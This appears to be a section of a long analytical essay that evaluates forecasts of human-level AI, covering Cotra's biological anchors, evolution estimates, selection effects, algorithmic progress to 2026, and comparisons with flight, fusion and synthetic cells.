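A billion years is really about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, but a factor of three hardly matters in an estimate this rough.

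The earlier figures from Shulman and Bostrom look very different from Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP, partly because they are speeds rather than totals. Shulman and Bostrom calculated that a computer would need to run at between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s to repeat a billion years of evolution in one year. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the total would be between 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP.

Their inputs are also uncertain. They assumed 10²⁵ neurons in the world, about a tenth of them in insects, while Eukaryote Writes Blog's *How many neurons are there?* estimates 10²³ to 10²⁴. Their lower limit also seems to contain a mistake. The least computationally demanding neuron model they mention needs about 1 FLOP/s per neuron, so 10²⁵ neurons running a billion times faster than in nature would need 10³⁴ FLOP/s, not 10³¹.

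A million H100 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, would take about three trillion years to reach Cotra's total of 10⁴¹ FLOP. The table shows when a cluster that started at this speed in 2026 and doubled in speed every two years could finish the computation within one year.

| Share of evolution's computation that engineers need | Total FLOP | Year |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 10⁴¹ | 2109 |
| One part in 100,000 | 10³⁶ | 2076 |
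| One part in 10 billion | 10³¹ | 2043 |

Shulman and Bostrom wrote that the savings from a more efficient search could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude "for aught we know". Repeating evolution would become feasible well after 2056 if the savings were 5 orders of magnitude, and well before then if they were 10. (Savings of 25 would reduce Cotra's total to ten seconds' work for one chip, which is absurd, but Shulman and Bostrom's upper estimate is much larger than hers.) Nobody has a good way to estimate the savings, so the calculation can't show whether repeating evolution is feasible within thirty years.

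### What the estimate leaves out

Cotra counted only the computation inside animals' nervous systems. Sempere objects that evolution also needed a world for the animals to live in, and that engineers would have to simulate one. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collected several estimates of how much computation this would take. One critic supposed that engineers would have to simulate the whole Earth molecule by molecule, which would take about 10⁶⁰ FLOP. Ege Erdil, a forecaster, instead calculated how much computation the energy the Earth has received from the Sun could power at the limit set by Landauer's principle, and got 10⁴⁵ FLOP.

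Simulating every molecule is almost certainly unnecessary. A commenter on Sempere's post suggested that programs might evolve intelligence by playing fairly simple games for a very long time. Shulman and Bostrom expect a purpose-built environment to work better than a copy of nature, since engineers could design it to reward abstract reasoning. They also considered evolving robots in the real world, which would need no simulated environment. But robots can't run faster than real time, so important stages of their evolution might take millions of years.

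Ahuja and Schmidt also lowered Erdil's estimate, because living things compute much less efficiently than Landauer's limit allows. They used the human body's rate of turning energy into computation and got 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, a fifth of Cotra's figure. They offer this as an upper limit. It may be a reasonable limit on how much computing animals did, but a digital computer could need much more to simulate the animals' surroundings.

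Cotra gave the evolution anchor only 10% of the weight in her forecast and treated it as a loose upper limit because she assumed human designers would search at least as efficiently as natural selection. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI researcher, thought 3% would be more appropriate because evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient. An environment that takes a lot of computing power to simulate would make evolution harder to repeat, but because blind search is inefficient, engineers who use better methods may never need to repeat it.

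### Why observers always find that intelligence evolved

The fact that evolution produced people may not show that it was likely to. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even if intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, any beings who evolve and wonder about it will find that it happened on their own planet. If intelligence was extraordinarily unlikely to evolve, engineers who repeated the Earth's history once would almost certainly fail, and they might have to simulate an immense number of planets to succeed.

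Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation. Suppose a universe has a million planets with life, and it seems equally probable at first that intelligence evolves on all of them or on just one. According to the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample of the observers who actually exist. Under both hypotheses, every observer lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, so finding oneself on such a planet is no evidence either way, and the hypotheses remain equally probable.

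The self-indication assumption adds that people should favor hypotheses on which more observers exist. If intelligence evolves on every planet, there are a million times as many civilizations as there would be if it evolved on one planet in a million, so the odds become a million to one that intelligence is easy to evolve. This would rescue the evolutionary argument almost completely, and Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to it.

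But the same principle has consequences that are hard to accept. Shulman and Bostrom point out that someone who accepts it and gives even a tiny probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us would have to become certain that such a world is real. They also calculate that if other evidence favored intelligence being extremely hard to evolve by a trillion trillion to one, a believer should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it isn't. A forecast of when engineers will succeed shouldn't depend on a principle that can outweigh so much evidence.

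The selection effect could also increase Cotra's estimate. Ahuja and Schmidt report a calculation by Erdil that adds as many as six orders of magnitude, or 40 years if computing power doubles every two years.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Some evidence about evolution is useful even to people who reject the self-indication assumption. The selection effect guarantees that observers will find intelligence in their own line of ancestors, but not that they will find clever animals anywhere else.

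The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses still evolved large nervous systems and good memories, and they use tools. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves. Without any training, a captive crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and can recognize themselves in mirrors. Biologists call it convergent evolution when similar abilities evolve separately.

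The strength of this evidence depends on how unlikely it would be if intelligence were hard to evolve. Suppose that under one hypothesis observers will find tool-using animals outside their own ancestry on every planet, and under another they will do so on only 1% of planets. If the two seemed equally probable at first, finding such animals on Earth makes the first hypothesis 100 times as probable as the second.

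This makes it unlikely that memory, learning and simple tool use were the difficult steps, but other steps could still have required great luck. All these animals inherited neurons from a common ancestor, and nervous systems like theirs may have evolved only once. That ancestor may also have had some less obvious feature that made later intelligence possible. Eyes, for example, evolved in many lines of animals, but they all use light-sensitive proteins that were already present in a common ancestor.

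The step from an ape's or a crow's abilities to a human's is another candidate, since it has happened only once. That evidence is ambiguous, because the first species to reach the human level may prevent others from doing so, and humans have already driven many animals to extinction. An octopus's brain might also work in a way that evolution couldn't have extended to the human level, just as nobody could turn an old chess program into a general reasoner by adding to it.

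Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, without the self-indication assumption, the evolutionary record is still compatible with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve. But the record rules out many particular ways that could have been true, so it should make people somewhat more confident that human-level AI is feasible. Luck in the early stages of evolution may not matter much for engineers. If neurons were the improbable step, for example, engineers can start with artificial neurons that already work, unless these lack some essential feature of real ones.

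### Why Chalmers put emulation first

Chalmers accepted that octopuses are evidence that intelligence is fairly easy to evolve. He also answered the objection that evolution was too complicated to repeat by pointing out that engineers need only a process that produces intelligence, not a replay of Earth's history. Still, he gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role because of his doubts about complexity and the selection effect.

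Relying on emulation was sensible for a conclusion about the next few centuries. A living brain is available for study, and no selection effect can mislead us about whether it works. The choice matters much less for a forecast about 2056, because emulation probably won't supply the software by then.

The earlier illustrative calculation used a 0.1 chance that copying a brain would supply the software by 2056, the same chance for repeating evolution, and 0.5 for training a system. On the evidence here, 0.1 looks generous for both copying and evolution. If each instead has a 0.03 chance and the three routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.5, or about 0.53 instead of 0.6. The product of the six premises' probabilities then falls from 41% to 36%, and nearly all of that 36% depends on training.

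## Getting the software by training: the biological anchors forecast

The remaining way to get the software is to train it. Nobody knows how to write a program by hand that can hold a conversation, but engineers can produce one by training a neural network on enough examples. The evolution anchor was one part of Cotra's 2020 forecast of when somebody could afford to train a transformative model. Her median was about 2050. Later checks suggest that this was too late, mainly because training methods improved much faster than she had assumed.

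### How training produces software

A language model begins as a network whose connections have random strengths. A training program feeds it a passage of text, and the network assigns a probability to each possible next word. Suppose the next word is "river" and the network gives it a probability of 1/8. Its error on that word, called the loss, is three bits, because halving 1 three times gives 1/8. Backpropagation then adjusts the connections to reduce the loss. Over billions of words the network gets better at predicting, and it can't get very good without learning grammar and many facts.

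Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, describes this stage, called pretraining, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The loss measures how well the resulting model can compress text. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, the model learns to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. The model attempts tasks, and the program strengthens whatever led to a good score.

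A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP

The loss falls fairly smoothly as engineers use larger networks, more text and more computation, so researchers can use small training runs to estimate how well a large one will do. Kaplan calls loss an excellent tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining.

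The date of human-level software therefore depends partly on when people can afford enough computation. Engineers also need suitable data, tasks they can score, and a network design capable of learning what they want. A forecast based on computation assumes they will have these in time.

### From the brain to a training run

Cotra first estimated how fast a transformative model must run. She used Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain and assumed that engineers' designs would need about ten times as much. Existing networks perform a fairly constant number of operations per parameter, so a model running at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would have roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, about as many as a brain has synapses.

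Larger networks need more training examples. Cotra estimated the number as 1,700 × *P*⁰·⁸, where *P* is the number of parameters. The computation for the whole training run is then

training FLOP = FLOP per second × seconds per example × number of examples

A network with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters would need about 6 × 10¹⁴ training examples. If each example lasts 32 seconds at human speed and the network uses 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, training takes 10¹⁶ × 32 × 6 × 10¹⁴, or about 2 × 10³² FLOP. If each example lasts a year, training takes about a million times as much computation.

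Cotra calls the length of an example the effective horizon length, meaning the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change has made the network better or worse. It is about a second for predicting the next word, but might be years for running a business. She considered the horizon length her largest source of uncertainty.

Cotra expected long horizons because people learn new skills far more efficiently than neural networks do. Professional players of the video game StarCraft train for a few years, whereas DeepMind's AlphaStar program needed 400,000 years' worth of play. She doubted that engineers would write a learning method as efficient as a person's, so she thought they would have to train a network to be good at learning. Testing whether the network could learn a new job might take months. By her formula, even training a model to learn unfamiliar video games as quickly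 as a person, in about an hour, would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would have cost $200 million in 2020, which might explain why nobody had built one.

She also saw several ways to shorten the horizon. Human judges can reward a promising step immediately, as parents praise a child for brushing its teeth long before the benefits appear. A model can also learn short steps of reasoning and combine them into long chains. Skills learned on short problems may carry over to longer ones, as the rules of addition do.

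Cotra divided the possible horizons into three ranges, added three other biological anchors, and weighted each of the six by how plausible she found it.

| Anchor | Median FLOP to train with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: a brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome: as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
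| Brain-sized network, horizon of hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of weeks to years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution: all animal nervous systems in history | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. The cumulative weight passes 50% in the fourth row of the table, so her central estimate is roughly 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. She used a wide range for every input, so her medians differ slightly from the simple formula's results. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives slightly different weights and medians in its summary of the forecast.

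The genome anchor is based on the fact that evolution searched through compact genomes, not every possible arrangement of synapses. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, and Cotra expected a brain-sized network to have hundreds of thousands of times as many parameters. She doubted that engineers would soon find such a compact design, but she thought the genome's size might indicate how much of a network's training has to consist of long examples.

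### The lifetime anchor

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. A person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity, and a brain performing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does this much computation in that time:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

A thousand H100 chips running at full speed could do that in twelve days. If training were as efficient as a child's learning, laboratories could have trained a human-level model years ago.

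Cotra raised the figure a thousandfold, to 10²⁷, and called the size of the adjustment somewhat arbitrary. One reason was that networks need much more experience than people do. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 3,000 years to read, or around a hundred of these 32-year lifetimes. Babies may also be born with knowledge from evolution, such as a sense of what faces look like. And manufactured things usually take far more energy to make than their natural counterparts.

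She then lowered the probability of all requirements below 10²⁷ FLOP and ruled out those below 10²³, the amount used to train AlphaStar. This raised the lifetime median to 10²⁸. AlphaStar's training run had cost about $1 million, and she argued that if a somewhat larger run could produce a model worth trillions, some company would already have paid for one. This is reasonable evidence against the lowest figures, but it depends on companies knowing what a larger run will produce before anyone has tried it.

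### When somebody could afford it

Epoch AI summarizes the three trends Cotra used to turn computation into dates:

- After 2025, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy (about $300 billion for the United States today).
- The price of computation halves about every two and a half years, until it has fallen a millionfold.
- Algorithmic progress halves the computation needed every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.

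These trends multiply effective compute by about 1.41, 1.32 and 1.26 to 1.41 a year, or 2.3 to 2.6 combined. At those rates, going from 10²³ FLOP in 2020 to Cotra's central requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ takes 27 to 31 years, until around 2050. Her full calculation includes a burst of spending before 2025, later limits on growth and the whole range of requirements. It gives an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid false precision. She moved her median to 2040 in August 2022, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*.

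Cotra put most of her work into the anchors. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that her estimates of the computation needed span over 20 orders of magnitude, and that she spent relatively little time on the three trends. Yet the trends matter more for the date. At 3.6-fold yearly growth, making the requirement ten times larger delays the date by less than two years. An error in the growth rate changes the waiting time for every order of magnitude, so it matters far more when computation must grow by twelve of them.

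### Growth was faster than Cotra expected

Tom Davidson, another researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a revised model in 2023 that allowed for AI speeding up AI research. This moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's data on what had happened since 2020. Using the newer figures in Davidson's model, he got 2030.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who has followed the debate for years, used Crox's comparison to work out what had gone wrong. He found that Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and on the price of computation, but had ignored the possibility that companies might run their chips for longer on each model. Their largest error was in algorithmic progress, which they expected to improve efficiency by about 30% a year. Epoch AI's data put the improvement at 200%, tripling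 efficiency each year. By Alexander's account, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold.

Algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of that gap on a logarithmic scale. The figure of 3.6 is easy to misread because Alexander also gives it as the *actual* growth in physical computation, which threefold algorithmic progress then raises to about 10.7. The 3.6 is also higher than the 2.3 to 2.6 implied by Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025, probably because she expected faster growth before then.

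Twelve orders of magnitude separate GPT-3's roughly 10²³ FLOP from a requirement of 10³⁵. The waiting time is the number of orders of magnitude divided by the logarithm of yearly growth:

12 ÷ log₁₀ 3.6 ≈ 22 years, or 2042

12 ÷ log₁₀ 10.7 ≈ 12 years, or 2032

The same calculation gives a date for each of Cotra's anchors.

| Anchor | 3.6-fold growth | 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
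| Horizon of seconds or minutes | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2039 | 2030 |
| Horizon of hours or days | 2041 | 2031 |
| Horizon of weeks to years | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

This arithmetic assumes that growth stays constant, although spending can't triple every year for long without exceeding what any company or country can pay. The blogger nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's forecast mostly restates the assumption that computing keeps getting cheaper. The arithmetic also treats an algorithmic improvement as interchangeable with more chips. It omits the data, the scoring of long tasks, the research itself and the possibility that AI speeds up the research. Its target is a transformative model, which may require more than human-level AI does.

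Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown on image classifiers. They found that by 2019 researchers could match AlexNet's performance with 44 times less computation than it had needed in 2012, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers can't directly optimize something that doesn't exist yet. She wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends", and that readers might want to raise or lower her figure.

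According to Alexander, later research showed that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies tenfold with the task. Researchers had already found most of the easy efficiency gains on AlexNet's task, but many remained for the most advanced models. He also agreed with Marius Hobbhahn that Cotra should have used ranges instead of single values for important trends. Ranges would have shown how much the forecast depended on algorithmic progress and given early dates a higher probability.

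David Schneider-Joseph raised another problem in a comment that Alexander reproduced in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated that AI would be about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, using comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they don't measure how good the algorithms of 2020 were. This makes it unclear why the forecast should count algorithmic progress from 2020. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, moving the starting point ten years in either direction changes the computing requirement by nearly five orders of magnitude.

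### Growth rates in late 2026

Growth in computing hardware has slowed since 2023 but is still very fast. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. In November, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold over a year. Capacity for running AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, grew 4.6-fold, but that figure covers using models, not training them.

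Estimates of algorithmic progress have risen. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts it at about sixfold a year, twice the rate in Crox's comparison. If training capacity grows as fast as total capacity, effective compute is now growing 7.8-fold (2.6 × 3) to 15.6-fold (2.6 × 6) a year. The slowdown in chips therefore needn't mean a slowdown in effective compute.

However, a single yearly multiplier can be misleading. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods save little or no computation in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his invented example, a method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Measuring progress only on the largest runs would then overstate how much easier the small ones have become. Part of the apparent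 algorithmic progress also comes from growth in computation, so algorithms would probably improve more slowly if that growth stopped.

In December 2026, Kaplan published figures suggesting that algorithms had contributed even more than outsiders thought. Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10²⁶ FLOP. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the computation and that many recent gains came from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

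An increase from 10²³ FLOP in 2020 to less than 10²⁶ in 2026 is growth of less than 3.2-fold a year. If algorithms improved sixfold a year over the same period, they contributed more to progress than the added computation did. Alexander's statement in February that progress since 2020 "really has come from compute" is hard to reconcile with Kaplan's account, although researchers need a lot of computation to find and test better algorithms.

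*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong, reports Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covers only "most" models, so the largest ones may have used more. The figure also covers only one company, and laboratories usually keep such numbers secret.

### What 10²⁶ operations means for the anchors

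A training run of 10²⁶ operations uses a hundred times Cotra's unadjusted figure for a human lifetime and a tenth of her adjusted one. Every other anchor is at least 100,000 times higher than 10²⁶. But her requirements assume the methods of 2020, so comparing them directly with a 2026 training run is a mistake.

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, six years of progress multiply efficiency by 3⁶, or 729. A 2026 run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then be worth about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 methods. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, it rises by a factor of 6⁶, or about 47,000, and the same run would be worth about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Both conversions are rough because of Davidson's point about scale, but they place the models of 2026 above the lifetime anchor and below the anchor for brain-sized networks with horizons of seconds or minutes. The central requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP is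 6,000 to 400,000 times higher than these estimates.

Kaplan's figure makes the highest of these anchors less plausible. If models in this range already do much of what people do at work, there is less reason to think that the rest will take another ten orders of magnitude. The figure does not refute any of the anchors on its own, because each is an estimate for a model that nobody has yet trained. The higher anchors would become more plausible again if models kept failing at something that only long experience can teach, such as becoming good at an unfamiliar job over several months.

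The success of recent models is also evidence for short horizons. Alexander draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that the anchor based on seconds has been "ruled out" because existing models already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours. He confuses the length of a task with the horizon in Cotra's formula, which is the amount of experience needed to judge a change during training. Pretraining gives a network feedback on every word. If the network then needs relatively little further training to do hours-long tasks, the skills it learned from short examples have carried over to longer tasks, which is one of the shortcuts Cotra described.

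A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of its top speed could now perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. A company with more chips could do a considerably larger training run on existing hardware, if it were willing to divert chips from experiments and customers.

### Whether the brain is any guide to training

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount in one is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. A brain consumes about 20 watts, for example, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive as soon as engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. The amount of computation needed depends on the method used to build the AI, and nobody knew what method would work. He also expected researchers to find one that needed less computation before anybody could afford the training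 runs in Cotra's forecast, so he thought AI would arrive sooner. In *Biological Anchors*, his first account of the dispute, Alexander mentions that Yudkowsky had offered even odds on 2030, though not altogether seriously.

The comparison with reading supports Yudkowsky's point about methods. GPT-3 was trained on about a hundred times as much experience as a person gets by age 32, and it still couldn't do most office jobs. Cotra knew this and adjusted for it, but she relied on her own judgment to set the size of the adjustment.

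Alexander replied in 2026 that progress had been smoother than Yudkowsky expected. He saw only two sharp changes, an increase in the size of training runs around 2010 and the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which spend extra computation working through a problem before they answer. He didn't think this was the kind of new method Yudkowsky had predicted. But he granted that Yudkowsky had been right to expect AI before 2050, either because deep learning would succeed quickly or because someone would find something better.

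A defender of Yudkowsky answered that reasoning models were such a change. Each earlier generation of OpenAI's GPT models had used about a hundred times the training computation of the one before, while GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much as GPT-4 and was still a large improvement. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports part of this. Three of its four measures of capability showed strong evidence of acceleration, and the cause was reasoning models. A forecast based only on training computation would have missed this acceleration. But reasoning models are still neural networks that engineers train by adjusting connections, so the change is much smaller than replacing deep learning would be.

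The defender also objected to averaging the anchors. Combining several estimates reduces error when each is a rough attempt at the right answer, but it can't help if the reasoning behind all of them is faulty. Tiny worms account for most of the computation in the evolution anchor, and the defender took this as a sign that the estimate had little to do with how human intelligence evolved. Alexander had said that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one hardly changes the result. This shows that the forecast doesn't depend on the worms, but the remaining anchor could still be wrong.

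The dates can't settle this dispute, because at 10.7-fold growth, anchors that differ by a factor of ten trillion all give dates between 2025 and 2037. Human-level AI in 2030 would be consistent with either a sound central anchor or a badly wrong one. Neither Cotra's late date nor Crox's more plausible one is therefore good evidence about whether the anchors were sound. The stronger reason to give the anchors little weight is that every step from a biological quantity to a training requirement depends on an adjustment that nobody could measure.

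Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, defended a more modest use of the method in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of its details, but thought it could still set rough limits on when transformative AI might arrive. The six-premise argument needs an upper limit, since its deadline is 2056 and an earlier date also counts. In the illustration, effective compute reaches all of Cotra's anchors by then, even at 3.6-fold growth. The main ways to miss the deadline are a sharp slowdown in growth or a necessary ability that training can't produce at any affordable scale.

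The illustrative calculation assumed a 0.5 chance that training would supply the software by 2056, which is about what Cotra's original growth rates imply. The faster growth since 2020 justifies a higher figure, such as 0.75. If the chances for copying a brain and repeating evolution stay at 0.03 each, the probability of the software premise rises from 0.53 to about 0.76, and the product of all six premises' probabilities rises from 36% to 52%.

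## Whether the argument proves too much

Checking an argument's premises one at a time can miss a fault in its structure. Another test is to apply the same form of argument to a different subject. If that leads to a false conclusion, the original argument proves too much, and something in it must be wrong even if nobody can say what.

In the classic example, from the eleventh century, Anselm of Canterbury defined God as the greatest being anyone can conceive and argued that God must exist, because a God who existed only in people's minds would be less great than a real one. A monk named Gaunilo applied the same reasoning to islands. The greatest island anyone can conceive would also be less great if it existed only in people's minds, so it must exist too. Gaunilo could make this objection without finding the faulty step, but Anselm's defenders had to name something that is true of God and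 false of islands. One later answer is that no island could be the greatest conceivable, since adding another palm tree would always improve it.

The same procedure works on the argument from the brain:

1. Write the argument with a blank in place of its subject.
2. Fill the blank with a subject for which the premises are equally true.
3. Check whether the conclusion is false.
4. If it is, look for a premise that is true of brains and false of the new subject. Add it to the argument and ask what evidence there is for it.

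The test fails if the new conclusion is merely surprising rather than false. It also fails if one of the original premises is false of the new subject, because the argument then doesn't lead to the new conclusion. Objections to AI can also prove too much. For example, van Rooij and colleagues' proof implies that machines can't learn to sort photographs.

### Birds, stars and cells

Suppose the argument has the form "nature does this by physical means, so people can build a machine that does it". Birds fly, and people built aircraft. Stars release energy by fusing atomic nuclei, and people have done the same in laboratories since the 1930s and in bombs since the 1950s. The conclusion is true in both cases, so neither counts against the claim that human-level machines are possible.

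The problem with the argument is the phrase "within decades", because a process can be physical and still take much longer than that to reproduce. Fusion is also a physical process, but the physicist Homi Bhabha was wrong when he predicted at a United Nations conference in 1955 that people would find a way to control fusion energy within twenty years.

The airplane took about a century to develop if the count starts with George Cayley's 1799 design for an aircraft with fixed wings and a tail, or four years if it starts in 1899, when the Wright brothers began working seriously on the problem. They made the first controlled, powered flight in December 1903 with an engine of about 12 horsepower. Nine days earlier, a machine built by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had fallen into the Potomac, although he had far more money and an engine of about 52 horsepower. The Wrights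 had learned to control an aircraft by flying gliders, and had tested some 200 wing shapes in a homemade wind tunnel. By 1903 engines were good enough, and Langley lacked this kind of knowledge about control and design, which is closer to what AI researchers would call software.

Fusion is a harder case. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Fusion Power*, gravity creates the right conditions in the Sun, but on Earth engineers have to heat the fuel to about 50 million degrees and keep it dense and confined for long enough to fuse. The Sun is also a very slow reactor, producing only about 280 watts per cubic metre of its core, less than the same volume of resting human bodies. It shines brightly because it is enormous, so it proves that fusion works, but not that it can work in anything the size of a power station.

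Physicists began serious work on controlled fusion around 1951. The Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy* describes how, in 2022, the National Ignition Facility, an American laboratory that fires lasers at a pellet of fuel, produced the first fusion reaction to give out more energy than the lasers delivered. According to *How close is nuclear fusion power?*, a page by the industrial software company AVEVA, that reaction gave out 1.5 times the energy put in, and one in April 2025 gave out more than four times. Those ratios count only the energy in the laser beams. The lasers draw about 300 megajoules of electricity to deliver two, so even the 2025 reaction returned less than 3% of the electricity used. ITER, the large international reactor in France, is still unfinished. US ITER's *Project Update* (2026) reports that workers installed the fifth of its nine vacuum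 vessel sections in May 2026.

Living cells are another existence proof. In 2010 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterial genome of about a million chemical letters and put it into a cell, which lived and divided. But they had copied nearly all the letters from a natural bacterium, and they hadn't built the cell that received the genome. In 2016 they cut the genome down to 473 genes and didn't know what 149 of them did. Other biologists set out in 2001 to assemble a living cell entirely from separate molecules, and that work was unfinished in the mid-2020s.

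| Natural example | Serious effort began | Outcome | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying animals | 1799 (Cayley) or 1899 (the Wrights) | Controlled, powered flight in 1903 | 104 or 4 |
| Fusion in stars | About 1951 | No power station by 2026 | 75 so far |
| Living cells | 2001 | No cell made wholly from separate molecules by the mid-2020s | About 25 so far |

AI research has taken 70 years so far, if we count from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956. Three cases with such arbitrary starting dates can't establish a typical waiting time, but they show that the fact that nature does something is compatible with almost any wait before people reproduce it.

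In *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), a talk against fears of runaway AI, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski accepts that thinking minds exist and that the brain is an ordinary, though extraordinarily complicated, arrangement of matter, but he doubts that anyone understands it well. He compares the science of the mind to seventeenth-century alchemy. The alchemists were careful experimenters, and they were right that matter consists of tiny particles that people can recombine, and even that one metal can become another. But they could not weigh the gases that escaped from their experiments, so they missed the basic rule that the products weigh as much as the ingredients. They also put mercury at the centre of their theories because it is liquid at room temperature, a property that turned out not to matter much.

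Cegłowski says that if those alchemists could read a modern chemistry book, they would learn that people can now make gold, but that it is radioactive and few people want it. The alchemists were right that gold could be made but wrong about nearly everything else, including the method, the date and the use. Cegłowski thinks present ideas about intelligence may contain similar mistakes that nobody can yet identify.

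The comparison was stronger in 2016 than it is now. No alchemist's experiment turned lead into something slightly more like gold, whereas AI researchers can measure steady improvement on tasks people care about. Cegłowski himself observed that AI researchers were succeeding by training fairly simple neural networks on huge amounts of data. Engineers can do that without a theory of the mind. His warning still applies to anyone who assumes the improvement will continue until machines can do everything an average person can.

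### What separates thinking from fusion

Defenders can point to four differences between human-level AI and the slower cases.

The most useful difference between cognition and other physical processes, such as fusion, is that cognition produces information. A fusion plant has to deliver heat and a cell has to make another cell, but an accountant delivers a completed tax return, which is the same whether neurons or chips produced it. Experiments are also easier. Researchers can copy a neural network exactly, change one part and compare the results within days, whereas fusion researchers may wait decades for their next large machine. The Wright brothers' wind tunnel similarly let them test many wing shapes quickly.

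That difference makes success more likely, but it doesn't show when it will come. Translation also produces only information, and bilingual people prove that it is possible. In 1954 a computer at IBM translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English, and the researchers suggested that the problem might be largely solved within three to five years. Good general translation took about sixty years, because the computers of 1954 were far too weak and nobody knew the right method.

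The second difference is that forecasters can measure the growth of a key input, computing power. This separates AI from fusion only if there is also a reason to think that the growth will last long enough, because fusion had a measured trend too. Physicists track progress in fusion by multiplying the density of the fuel, its temperature and how long they can confine its energy. From about 1970 to the late 1990s, this product doubled roughly every two years, about as fast as the number of transistors on a chip. Progress then slowed because the next step required a machine as large as ITER.

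The third is that engineers needn't copy nature's design. Cegłowski points out that a motorcycle is faster than a cheetah, which might have seemed impossible before the industrial age, and that evolution could never have reached the motorcycle's design directly. Aircraft designers also did much better once they stopped trying to make wings flap. A human-powered aircraft with flapping wings, built at the University of Toronto, flew for about 20 seconds in 2010, more than a century after the Wrights' first flight. This supports the claim that human-level AI could arrive long before anyone can emulate a brain. But somebody still has to find the other design, so the defence leaves everything depending on the software premise.

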